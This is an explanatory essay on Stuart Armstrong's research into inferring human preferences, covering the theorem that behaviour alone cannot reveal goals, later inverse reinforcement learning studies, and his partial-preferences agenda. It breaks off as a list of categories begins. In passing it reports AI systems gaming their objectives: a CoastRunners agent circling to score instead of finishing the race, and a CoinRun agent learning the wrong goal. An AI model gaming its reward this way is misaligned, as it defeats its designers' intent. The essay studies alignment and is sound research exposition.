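# Synthesising human preferences, model splintering and concept extrapolation: Stuart Armstrong's research programme from 2017 to Aligned AI

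## What was this project, and what does a reader need to know first?

From 2017 onwards Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training, worked on the problem of how a machine could learn what a person wants and keep acting on it correctly in unforeseen situations. This is a problem in AI alignment. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Armstrong began with individuals. His programme produced a proof about the limits of learning from behaviour, a plan for building one consistent goal out of a person's inconsistent preferences, and a theory of what happens to goals when circumstances change. It also led to a company, Aligned AI, which set out to turn the theory into software.

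A household example illustrates most of the difficulty. Suppose a woman who says she is on a diet has a software assistant that plans her meals and does her shopping. She eats cake most evenings, and the assistant has to draw up next week's list. She may want to lose weight but give in each evening to a temptation she would rather not have. She may be content to eat cake, and talk about dieting because her friends do. Or she may want both, with the strength of each desire varying through the day, and never have settled which matters more. Putting cake on the list would let her down in the first case and please her in the second, but her evenings look the same in both.

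An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. A policy is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation, such as eating porridge at breakfast and cake after dinner. It completely describes the agent's behaviour. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and researchers treat the agent as pursuing high scores. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the policy as a map $\pi: S \to A$ from states to actions, and the reward function as a map $R: S \times A \to [-1, 1]$ from a state and an action to a number. The assistant can observe at least part of the woman's policy, but it has to infer her reward function.

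In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and the software finds by trial and error a policy that collects a great deal of reward. Problems usually come from how the reward function is written. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a program never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. The first algorithms, from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 and from Pieter Abbeel and Ng in 2004, searched for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

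That search takes for granted that the person acts optimally, which nobody does. A later and now more common version allows for mistakes. It assumes that people choose an action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that they usually take the better option and sometimes slip. The assumption goes by the name of noisy, or Boltzmann, rationality. Applied to a choice between cake and fruit, with a single score for each, it gives

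$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{e^{R(\text{cake})}}{e^{R(\text{cake})} + e^{R(\text{fruit})}}.$$

If the woman eats cake on eight evenings out of ten, cake's score must be $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, higher than fruit's. The assistant concludes that she prefers cake and that the two evenings of fruit were slips. Another month of the same behaviour will increase its confidence in this conclusion.

For a struggling dieter this is backwards, because her lapses aren't noise. They go in one direction, since an immediate pleasure outweighs a larger harm that comes later. Suppose a slice of cake gives her 0.5 units of pleasure and later does 0.8 units of harm to her health, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. At noon, when both lie ahead, an evening slice is worth half of 0.5 minus half of 0.8, or −0.15, so she resolves to refuse it. At the table, the pleasure counts in full, so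 the slice is worth 0.5 minus 0.4, or 0.1, and she eats it. The numbers are invented, but economists and psychologists know the pattern well as time-inconsistency, and Armstrong and Mindermann list it among the systematic ways people depart from rationality. Owain Evans and colleagues had already written programs in 2015 that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases of this sort. Armstrong and Mindermann knew of no general method that would do the same for whatever biases a person has.

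### Why infer a goal at all?

The assistant could skip the inference and learn the woman's policy, shopping as she shops. It would then buy cake because she does, regardless of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers would often rather learn a reward function when the machine must do better than the human, work in a new environment, or be interpretable. A reward function is also usually far more compact than a policy. "Lose five kilos, but keep Sunday lunch with the family" fits on one line, while the policy that follows from it needs an entry for every menu the woman might open.

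Armstrong has a picture for the difference, which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview. Newly hatched turtles crawl towards the light, because the sea was traditionally lighter than the land. They have the right action for the circumstances and no goal behind it, and on a shore with artificial lighting the rule fails them. An animal that wanted to reach the water, and could plan, would turn its back on the lamps. (He offers this as part of a "just-so story" about evolution, for inspiration, and doesn't claim that it is accurate.)

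A machine that copies a person goes wrong roughly as badly as that person does. But a machine that learns goals can infer the wrong reward function and pursue it with more skill than any person has, and the better it plans, the more harm the error does.

A reward function scores behaviour step by step, while a utility function scores complete outcomes or histories, so that any two can be ranked. For example, it could rank a year with forty slices of cake and four kilos lost against a year with no cake and six kilos lost. Armstrong's 2019 plan was to finish with a utility function. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a reply to the plan, describes the end product as a utility function over world-histories.

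In the interview, Armstrong says he wants a utility function for its stability and doesn't admire utility functions as such. He argues that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses value for nothing, and that the pressure to stop losing it pushes the agent towards a utility function anyway, perhaps in a way that nobody controls. The standard illustration is a person who will pay a penny to swap fruit for cake, another to swap the cake for yoghurt, and a third to swap the yoghurt for fruit. She ends where she started, three pennies poorer and willing to make the same swaps again. Yet people live with preferences like hers. Burden and colleagues point out that humans do not obviously choose their behaviour to maximise a utility function, and that human-level intelligence therefore can't require it. If so, the assistant will not find a finished utility function by studying its owner more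 closely, and someone has to construct one.

### What happens in a new situation?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples. The range of situations those examples come from is called the training distribution, and an input unlike anything in that range is out-of-distribution. For example, suppose an email filter learned to recognise spam in an English office, where messages in foreign languages were nearly always junk. Its owner then moves to Lisbon, and her landlord and bank begin writing to her in Portuguese. The filter keeps sorting as before, without any warning, and puts the landlord's emails in the junk folder. In the old office, "foreign" and "unwanted" went together so closely that a filter could learn to detect either one and perform equally well, and nobody could have told from the messages there which it had learned.

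The dieter's assistant could fail in the same way if a manufacturer brought out a cake that has no effect on weight. Losing weight, eating wholesome food and resisting sweet things all required the same shopping list until then, but now they would require different ones. The assistant's records of past evenings would not settle which of the three its owner cares about.

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that the first three problems are relatively easy to deal with but the last is not. He gave the example of a country that elects someone dubious, who then starts to do very authoritarian things. Citizens believe they should resist tyranny, but they also believe they should accept an election result they dislike and work through democratic means. This case has features of both situations. In his view,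 people who have never considered such a case don't have a preference about it that even a very careful observer could discover.

### The programme and its people

The stages of Armstrong's work share one idea. Behaviour, stated wishes and training examples all fit more than one interpretation of a goal, so whoever builds an AI system must add a way to choose among the interpretations. His proposals for what to add changed over the years.

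Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that one cannot infer what an agent wants from its behaviour if its rationality is also unknown. They released their paper in 2017 and published it in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2019 Armstrong responded to this result with a research agenda for finding a person's partial preferences in her mental models and combining them into one utility function. In 2020 he recast the difficulty as "model splintering", which happens when features that used to go together no longer do, as with the filter in Lisbon. His remedy became "concept extrapolation", which means carrying a concept over into changed circumstances in a sensible way. AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) introduces it with two examples: whether a picture of a novel combination of sausage and bread contains a hot dog, and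 what becomes of "mass" when one learns that the world obeys special relativity. When the concept is a value, Armstrong speaks of value extrapolation, which he calls necessary for AI alignment and "almost sufficient" in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022). The company opened in February 2022. In 2023 it reported a result in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program can learn to run to the right when its makers wanted it to fetch a coin. Its later work has moved towards chatbots, and Aligned AI (2025) presents "AI Chaperones", a framework for detecting and preventing parasocial relationships, in which users form one-sided attachments to chatbots.

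Armstrong trained in pure mathematics and has an Oxford doctorate in geometry. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, hired him and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 (Sandberg 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). Much of his earlier work there looked for ways to make a powerful system safe without giving it the right goal. With Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom he studied "oracles", systems kept isolated and used for answering questions, and with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind he worked on agents that an operator can safely interrupt. In the 2019 interview he distinguished these methods, which are ways to get useful work out of a machine that does not share human preferences, from his new agenda, which aimed at a machine that is motivated to do the right thing. He described the agenda as "doing everything the hard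 way".

Mindermann contributed equally to the 2017 paper. He did his part of the work at the institute, though the published version lists his affiliation as the Vector Institute in Toronto. Rebecca Gorman, Aligned AI's co-founder and chief executive, met Armstrong through his work on the same question. Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up ...*, reports that she was living in San Francisco when she heard him give a talk arguing that an AI will misjudge what a human wants if it has only data about the human's behaviour. They founded the company after a long research collaboration. The EA Forum's *Aligned AI* entry lists it as a benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose beside profit. In March 2022, Armstrong wrote on that forum that the Oxford-based start-up intended to implement solutions to the alignment problem and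 distribute them to whoever was developing powerful AI.

This work began at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the institute in 2005, initially for three years, to bring philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together on large questions about humanity's future. In its closing statement, the institute attributed its closure to growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, a little over two years after Armstrong and Gorman had started their company.

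## Why can behaviour alone not show what a person wants?

The dieter's assistant has only her behaviour from which to infer both what she wants and how reliably her choices get her what she wants. If it were told that her evening slices of cake were lapses, it could infer that she wished to lose weight, and vice versa. Armstrong and Mindermann gave each unknown its own symbol and asked how far behaviour narrows down the pair.

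### Planners and rewards

In their model, a person has a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a map $p: \mathcal{R} \to \Pi$ from the set of reward functions to the set of policies. It represents how the person turns what she wants into action, including her foresight, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that collects the most reward, and a forgetful person's planner returns one that collects less. If the person's actual policy is $\dot\pi$, a pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her behaviour when $p(R) = \dot\pi$.

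Armstrong and Mindermann make the assistant's job as easy as possible by assuming that it knows the environment and the whole of $\dot\pi$, including what she would do in situations that never come up. It can already predict her perfectly, so more data about her behaviour cannot remove any remaining ambiguity about what she wants.

Their first theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$ there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function, including one that has her wanting to gain weight. The theorem also puts almost no limit on the planner, which only has to return $\dot\pi$ for at least one reward function.

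Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Two different goals can also make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough other environments. Watching more environments doesn't resolve the new ambiguity, because a planner that ignores the reward function it is given can reproduce the person's behaviour in every environment.

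Suppose the dieter makes two decisions in a day, neither of which affects the other. At noon she plans tomorrow's shopping and picks fruit over cake. In the evening, at a friend's table, she picks cake over fruit. Let $R_{\text{diet}}$ give 1 for fruit and −1 for cake on both occasions. One planner that fits her choices when combined with $R_{\text{diet}}$ selects the higher-scoring dessert at noon and cake at the table regardless of the score, like someone who plans well but gives in to temptation. Another selects fruit at noon regardless of the score, like someone who buys it to please her friends, and the higher-scoring dessert at the table. Combined with $-R_{\text{diet}}$, under which she wants cake, this second planner also produces fruit at noon and cake in the evening.

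People might seriously propose either of those explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three that nobody would, which they call degenerate. The construction uses a greedy planner $p_g$, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and a reward function $R_{\dot\pi}$, which gives 1 for doing what she actually does and 0 for anything else.

- The indifferent planner $p_{\dot\pi}$ with the reward function 0. This planner returns $\dot\pi$ for any input, so it returns fruit and then cake. On this account she wants nothing and acts from habit.
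- The greedy planner with $R_{\dot\pi}$. At noon fruit scores 1 and cake 0, and in the evening the scores are reversed, so taking the maximum gives fruit and then cake. On this account she wants exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- The anti-greedy planner $-p_g$, which takes the action with the lowest reward, with $-R_{\dot\pi}$. At noon fruit scores −1 and cake 0, and in the evening the scores are reversed, so taking the minimum again gives fruit and then cake. On this account every single thing she does is a mistake.

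All five explanations predict the same day. They differ in what an assistant would do for her if it took the reward function and pursued it competently. The standard measure of the damage is regret, the value lost by following a policy $\pi$ instead of the best one:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi},$$

where $V_R^{\pi}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect to collect and $V_R^{*}$ is the most that any policy can. If she really wants to diet, two helpings of fruit are worth 2, two of cake are worth −2, and one of each is worth 0.

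| Planner | Reward function | The assistant's choices for noon and evening | Regret if she wants to diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans well, gives in at the table | $R_{\text{diet}}$ | fruit, fruit | 0 |
| Pleases her friends at noon, herself at the table | $-R_{\text{diet}}$ | cake, cake | 4 |
| Indifferent | 0 | any | 0 to 4 |
| Greedy | $R_{\dot\pi}$ | fruit, cake | 2 |
| Anti-greedy | $-R_{\dot\pi}$ | cake, fruit | 2 |

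An assistant that can't tell which row is right might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well on all of them, but every policy has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function. This bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied machines that receive a distorted reward signal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to distorted behaviour. Let $R$ be the reward function with the widest gap between the best policy's value $M$ and the worst policy's value $m$. That gap, $M - m$, is the worst possible regret. A policy worth $v$ under $R$ has regret $M - v$. Under $-R$ the best attainable value is $-m$ and the policy is worth $-v$, so its regret is $v - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so one of them must be at least half of it.

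In the dessert example the worst possible regret is 4, and an assistant that tossed a coin for each dessert would keep its expected regret to 2 or less under every reward function. No policy can guarantee better. The same problem can arise with only two candidate goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, in which the reward may be for being in one or for being in the other. In that example, a machine can do no better than alternate between the states, and it loses half the attainable value whichever one is rewarded. These worst cases show that learning from behaviour can't guarantee a good outcome. They don't show how likely a bad one is, because that depends on which goals people are likely to have.

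### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists constantly face this sort of ambiguity. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, and scientists choose a simple one. Theorem 1 belongs to a family of results called no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method of learning works without assumptions. The usual way round them is Occam's razor, the assumption that simple explanations are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor doesn't rule out the planner that ignores its input, even though that planner looks contrived.

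They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities, for instance by halving an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program.

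If a program prints a planner and a reward function compatible with her behaviour, adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function makes it print her policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. A program for $R_{\dot\pi}$ runs the policy and returns 1 if the action in question matches the policy's output, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner is a loop that finds a maximum, and the indifferent planner is the policy with an unused input attached. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

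To make this exact, one has to name a programming language, because complexity depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of the dieter's behaviour has the one-character program "0" and every other explanation needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language $c$-reasonable if turning any planner-reward pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or reversing the signs of both its parts, adds at most $c$ bits. Their Proposition 7 states that in such a language the degenerate pairs are all within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair. The proof applies these conversions to the simplest pair. The result depends heavily on the definition of "reasonable", but its conditions are easy to meet, since ordinary programming languages express these operations briefly.

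Proposition 8 is even simpler and, in practice, more worrying. Define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the sign of its input before planning, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, so whenever $(p, R)$ fits a person's behaviour, $(-p, -R)$ fits it too. The second pair is at most $c$ bits more complex than the first. Suppose an assistant has found the sensible account of the dieter, in which she wants fruit but gives in at the table. Another account is almost as simple and fits equally well: she wants cake, and when she plans ahead she reliably picks the dessert she wants least. A simplicity prior therefore gives the assistant no substantial reason to choose between doing what she wants and doing the opposite.

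Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. The pair $(p_g, R_{\dot\pi})$ is short to write but slow to run if the greedy planner has to run her whole policy once for every action it considers. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann count running time as well as length. The indifferent planner is unaffected, since it ignores its input and takes about as long as the policy alone. The greedy pairs also remain simple if the planner can read the reward function's source code, find the policy inside it and run that once. Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out all three degenerate pairs, but one can split the situations into two groups, use the indifferent explanation in one and the greedy explanation in the other, and adjust the split to get any balance.

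### Is the sensible explanation really more complicated?

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the lowest possible complexity, but not that the sensible pair is more complex. If the sensible pair were equally simple, it would remain a candidate under a simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex (Conjecture 9), and they call their arguments for this mostly qualitative. They have no formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they point out that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

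How probable the sensible pair is relative to the degenerate pairs depends on the difference in their complexity. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits and $c$ is 200, so the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,200 bits. If the sensible pair takes 1,001,000 bits, a prior that halves the weight for each bit makes it at least $2^{800}$ times less probable than any of them. If it takes 1,000,100 bits, it could be more probable than they are.

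Their opening argument is that human irrationality is highly detailed. In experiments on anchoring, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. An adequate planner has to get the size of this bias right and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information. Two of them imply that she never errs, and the third implies that she errs by the same amount at every step.

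This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but so is the policy, which already includes how much she would pay for chocolate after seeing any given number. Once the policy and the reward function are fixed, anyone who knows the environment can calculate her regret in every situation, so the measurements of bias add no further information. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that information beyond the policy is what matters, and they turn to other evidence for it.

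People disagree about what is rational. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects the values people report. Any decomposition of the dieter's behaviour would therefore depend partly on factors such as the culture of the person making it and how they were asked.

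The evidence shows that extra choices are necessary, but it is much less clear how many bits they require. Picking one of a thousand equally defensible viewpoints takes only about ten bits, which could easily fit within $c$. Picking separately for each of several hundred biases would take hundreds. The studies didn't measure this, and disagreement between people doesn't by itself show whether their outlooks differ in a few large ways or a great many small ones.

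Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that thinkers have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour for thousands of years without finding one. Economists' theory of revealed preference is simple and explicit, but it implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't want it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this record indicative but not proof, which seems fair.

A serious objection to the conjecture is that her behaviour comes from a brain, and the shortest program for the behaviour may well imitate how the brain produces it. If brains contained something like a reward function and something like a planner, the shortest program might contain both. The sensible pair would then be barely more complex than the policy, and the conjecture would be false. Whether brains are organised this way is an open question, and it would be surprising if the parts corresponded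 neatly to what we call wants and mistakes. Even if they did, the degenerate pairs and the sensible pair's mirror image would still be as simple as the sensible pair. Proposition 8 doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to stop an assistant from relying on simplicity.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Yet people constantly judge each other's wishes and weaknesses, and often agree. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that come from neither observation nor a preference for simplicity. They call these beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational "normative assumptions". They regard the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In the dieter's case, the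 behaviour is the "is" and the goal that the assistant should serve is the "ought". Noisy rationality is also a normative assumption, though a bad one for a dieter whose lapses all go the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to find a minimal set of assumptions and learn the rest from data.

A machine's assumptions here also determine what it treats as manipulation. If an advertisement induces someone to buy a product, a system may conclude that she likes it. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann compare the possible explanations. She may be acting rationally on the tastes she has after seeing the advertisement, or her tastes may be unchanged and the advertisement may have overridden them. Her new behaviour is bad for her only under the second explanation, and her purchases give no reason to prefer it to the first.

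Later researchers have mostly tried particular assumptions and measured how well they work. The most direct experimental test came from Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Shah's group wanted a neural network to learn the demonstrator's planner, whatever its biases, rather than specifying the biases by hand as Evans and colleagues had. They accepted that the theorem makes this impossible without further assumptions, and began by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption is not enough, because a demonstrator who maximises $R$ in every task behaves just like one whose reward is $-R$ and who always minimises it. So they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

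The second addition gets round Theorem 1. Behaviour ordinarily shows a planner's output for one unknown reward function, whereas an observer who knows several reward functions can see how the output changes with the reward function. The observer could then detect an indifferent planner, because its output would stay the same. But the observer must learn those reward functions from something other than behaviour.

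They simulated demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Six demonstrators chose without noise: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two that overvalued nearby rewards as the dieter does. Six more were noisy versions of these. Each learning method received 8,000 demonstrations. They scored each method by the true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

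Averaged over the twelve demonstrators, the method that assumed optimality scored 67.0% and the one that assumed noisy rationality scored 79.7%. Learning the planner scored 89.5% with 7,000 of the demonstrations labelled with their true rewards. It scored 86.4% without any labels if the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent. When Shah and colleagues left out that step, and with it the assumption of near-optimality, the score fell to 2.6%.

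The network without the near-optimality assumption also predicted behaviour best for all six noiseless demonstrators. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with the assumption. Yet it had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, as the theorem would lead one to expect. An exact planner that assumed the optimal demonstrator was optimal recovered 98.1% of the reward but predicted only 25.7% of the demonstrator's moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

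Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a planner was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate network. The network recovered between 86% and 89% for that same demonstrator. But the exact planner was fragile, scoring 8.7% when the demonstrator was optimal apart from random noise. All these tests used toy grids and artificial demonstrators, whose goals the experimenters knew because they had chosen them.

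If an assumption is unavoidable, it matters how accurate it has to be. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, have studied this since 2022 by assuming a particular planner and asking what happens when it is slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that a method that assumes perfect rationality works only if that assumption is exactly right, while one that assumes noisy rationality can still work when people depart from it a good deal. Provided that people take every action at least occasionally, the second method finds a reward function with the right optimal behaviour if and only if the best action in every situation is also the one people take most often. It would therefore work for a clumsy dieter who means to eat fruit and usually does, but not for one who wants to eat fruit and has cake on eight evenings out of ten.

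They found much less tolerance for errors about the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much a person values a reward one step in the future. This is because of potential shaping, which assigns every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole lifetime the additions cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. Her behaviour is unchanged, so an observer can't tell whether the additions are there. But if the observer uses a slightly different discount factor $\gamma'$, each step leaves a term $(\gamma - \gamma')\Phi(s')$ that doesn't cancel. However small the difference, a large enough $\Phi$ will make these terms outweigh everything she cares about.

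*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) quantifies the problem using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. With any error in the discount factor or in the model of how actions change the world, however small, no method based on the usual planners can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. At 0.5, the two are nearly unrelated. Even an exactly correct planner may not support conclusions about new environments, because reward functions that agree in the old environment can differ in the new one.

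Like the half-maximal regret bound, these guarantees concern worst cases, which a method with a sensible bias towards ordinary reward functions might seldom meet. In experiments reported in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a wrong planner can cause large errors, but these shrink as the planner improves. They also showed that irrationality can be informative. In one of their examples, a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the reward she prefers. An observer who knows that she is over-optimistic learns more from her behaviour than from the rational person's.

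The dieter's preferences are harder to infer. The standard planners discount the future at a constant rate, which rules out her time-inconsistency. Hyperbolic discounting allows for it, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, showed that the behaviour of people like her generally does not contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best by their own standards.

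Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on added assumptions to infer a unique reward from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behaviour does not identify a reward without further structure, and sets out ways of supplying it. One recent condition, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to van der Laan and colleagues, is that the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Combined with noisy rationality, this determines the rewards exactly. For example, if the dieter's assistant knew that fruit scored 0, it could put cake's score at 1.39, rather than knowing only that cake scored 1.39 more than fruit. This unique answer is still wrong if the dieter wants to lose weight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general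 point that when the assumed model of decision-making is false, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

Some added assumptions are easier to accept. If a woman passes the cake to a friend, she may dislike cake or she may be generous. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that an observer can separate the two by watching people in several different groups, if the observer assumes that each person's reward consists of her own interests plus some weight on other people's. Another response is to give up on a single answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the ambiguity from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation given what the observer cannot determine. This helps to anticipate what an agent might do, but an assistant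 that has to order the shopping still needs to pick a goal.

None of these results refutes Armstrong and Mindermann. Each method that recovers a reward function restricts the planner, the reward function or both, as they said it would have to. A more radical criticism is that their theorems assume a correct pair $(p, R)$ exists and show only that behaviour can't locate it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes being unsure which utility function a person has from being unsure whether she has one. If the dieter has never settled whether she cares more about cake or her weight, there may be no correct pair.

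Armstrong and Mindermann suggested looking for more evidence in the calculations behind a person's behaviour. In their last appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to attract Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals require opposite outcomes in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Her calculations would differ, however. If she wanted the money, she would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. If she wanted to attract Bob, she would estimate it from his manner and call if it was below one half.

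Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning could therefore learn what her behaviour does not show, if they knew which part of the reasoning stood for the cards and which for Bob. In a program, they could tell from the variable names, provided that the names mean what they seem to mean, but a brain has no such labels. On the Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless one also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned its beliefs, preferences and biases.

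## Where did the 2019 agenda look for preferences instead?

Armstrong's 2019 agenda looked for preferences in the judgements people make inside their own mental models. The function that Byrnes found missing would have to identify these judgements in a brain. When the dieter thinks about this evening, she pictures a slice of cake and perhaps the bathroom scales tomorrow morning, and one version of the scene seems better to her than another. Armstrong defines that comparison as a preference, whether or not she acts on it or admits to it.

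In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong argues that both behaviour and testimony can mislead. People lie in politics, in court and in social situations, but someone who knows she is lying has a mental model that differs from what she says. The dieter may tell her host that she adores the cake while picturing how pleased she would be to have refused it. By Armstrong's definition, her preference is in what she pictures rather than in what she tells her host.

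The impossibility theorem no longer applies, because it concerns behaviour alone. Armstrong's definition can assign different preferences to the two versions of Alice at the poker table, even though both call. But Armstrong acknowledges that the definition is itself a normative assumption. Someone could trace every neuron in the dieter's head and still maintain, without contradicting the evidence, that she really wants whatever she would choose after a year's reflection.

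The definition also conflicts with some forms of functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that a mental state counts as a belief or a desire because of what causes it and what it causes. If functionalists consider only how a whole person's perceptions lead to her actions, they must conclude that two people with the same policy want the same things, which Armstrong denies. Functionalists who also consider how mental states affect one another can accept his definition.

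*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally against treating human preferences as basic, whether as things that exist, as a route to knowledge or as a standard for what an AI should do. Armstrong's construction is open to at least the last of these criticisms, because it is built only from human preferences.

### Partial preferences

Armstrong calls these comparisons partial preferences. A partial preference compares situations, usually two, that differ along only one axis. His examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, not wanting to go down an alley for fear of being mugged, and feeling that something is much worse if there are witnesses. In the interview he describes someone who would like company at the cinema. Her mental model contains the film, herself and a friend who is either there or not, and almost everything else in the universe could change without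 affecting her judgement.

In his early formal version, which he recalls in *Toy model piece 4*, Armstrong split a description of the world into foreground variables $Y$, which the person is comparing, and background variables $Z$, which cover the rest. She prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ when

$$(y^+, z) \succ (y^-, z) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z,$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than". His example is preferring a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin, in two worlds that are otherwise identical.

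Requiring the preference to hold "for every $z$" is a strong condition. If the dieter pictures an ordinary Tuesday and prefers fruit to cake, the formula implies that she also prefers fruit at her daughter's wedding, and in a world where cake has no effect on weight, though she wasn't thinking about either. Armstrong had trouble settling on a definition. He later marked the one in *Partial preferences and models* obsolete and pointed readers to a newer version.

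Each partial preference also has a weight, or intensity. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong represents a judgement as a function $J$ of two sets of imagined situations. The sign of $J$ shows which set the person prefers, and reverses if the two sets are swapped. The size of $J$ shows how strong the preference is, though Armstrong admits that this is difficult to define. Only relative weights matter when combining preferences. For instance, avoiding a mugging might matter twenty times as much to the person as a shorter walk home.

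A commenter objected that someone may prefer an apple today and an orange tomorrow, which seems to give $J$ two opposite signs for the same pair. Armstrong replied that such a preference is conditional, so the circumstances belong in the description. The commenter accepted this but worried that if people can so easily overlook a condition on a preference about fruit, an AI built on the same formalism may overlook conditions that matter more.

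Subconscious models count too, which creates awkward cases. Most people fear touching fire and are content to keep that fear, but someone who is afraid of flying may wish she weren't. On a roller coaster, people want some of the fear but not all of it. Armstrong does not treat reflexes as values, but he does count a person's attitude towards her own reflexes.

The agenda sorts partial preferences into six categories:

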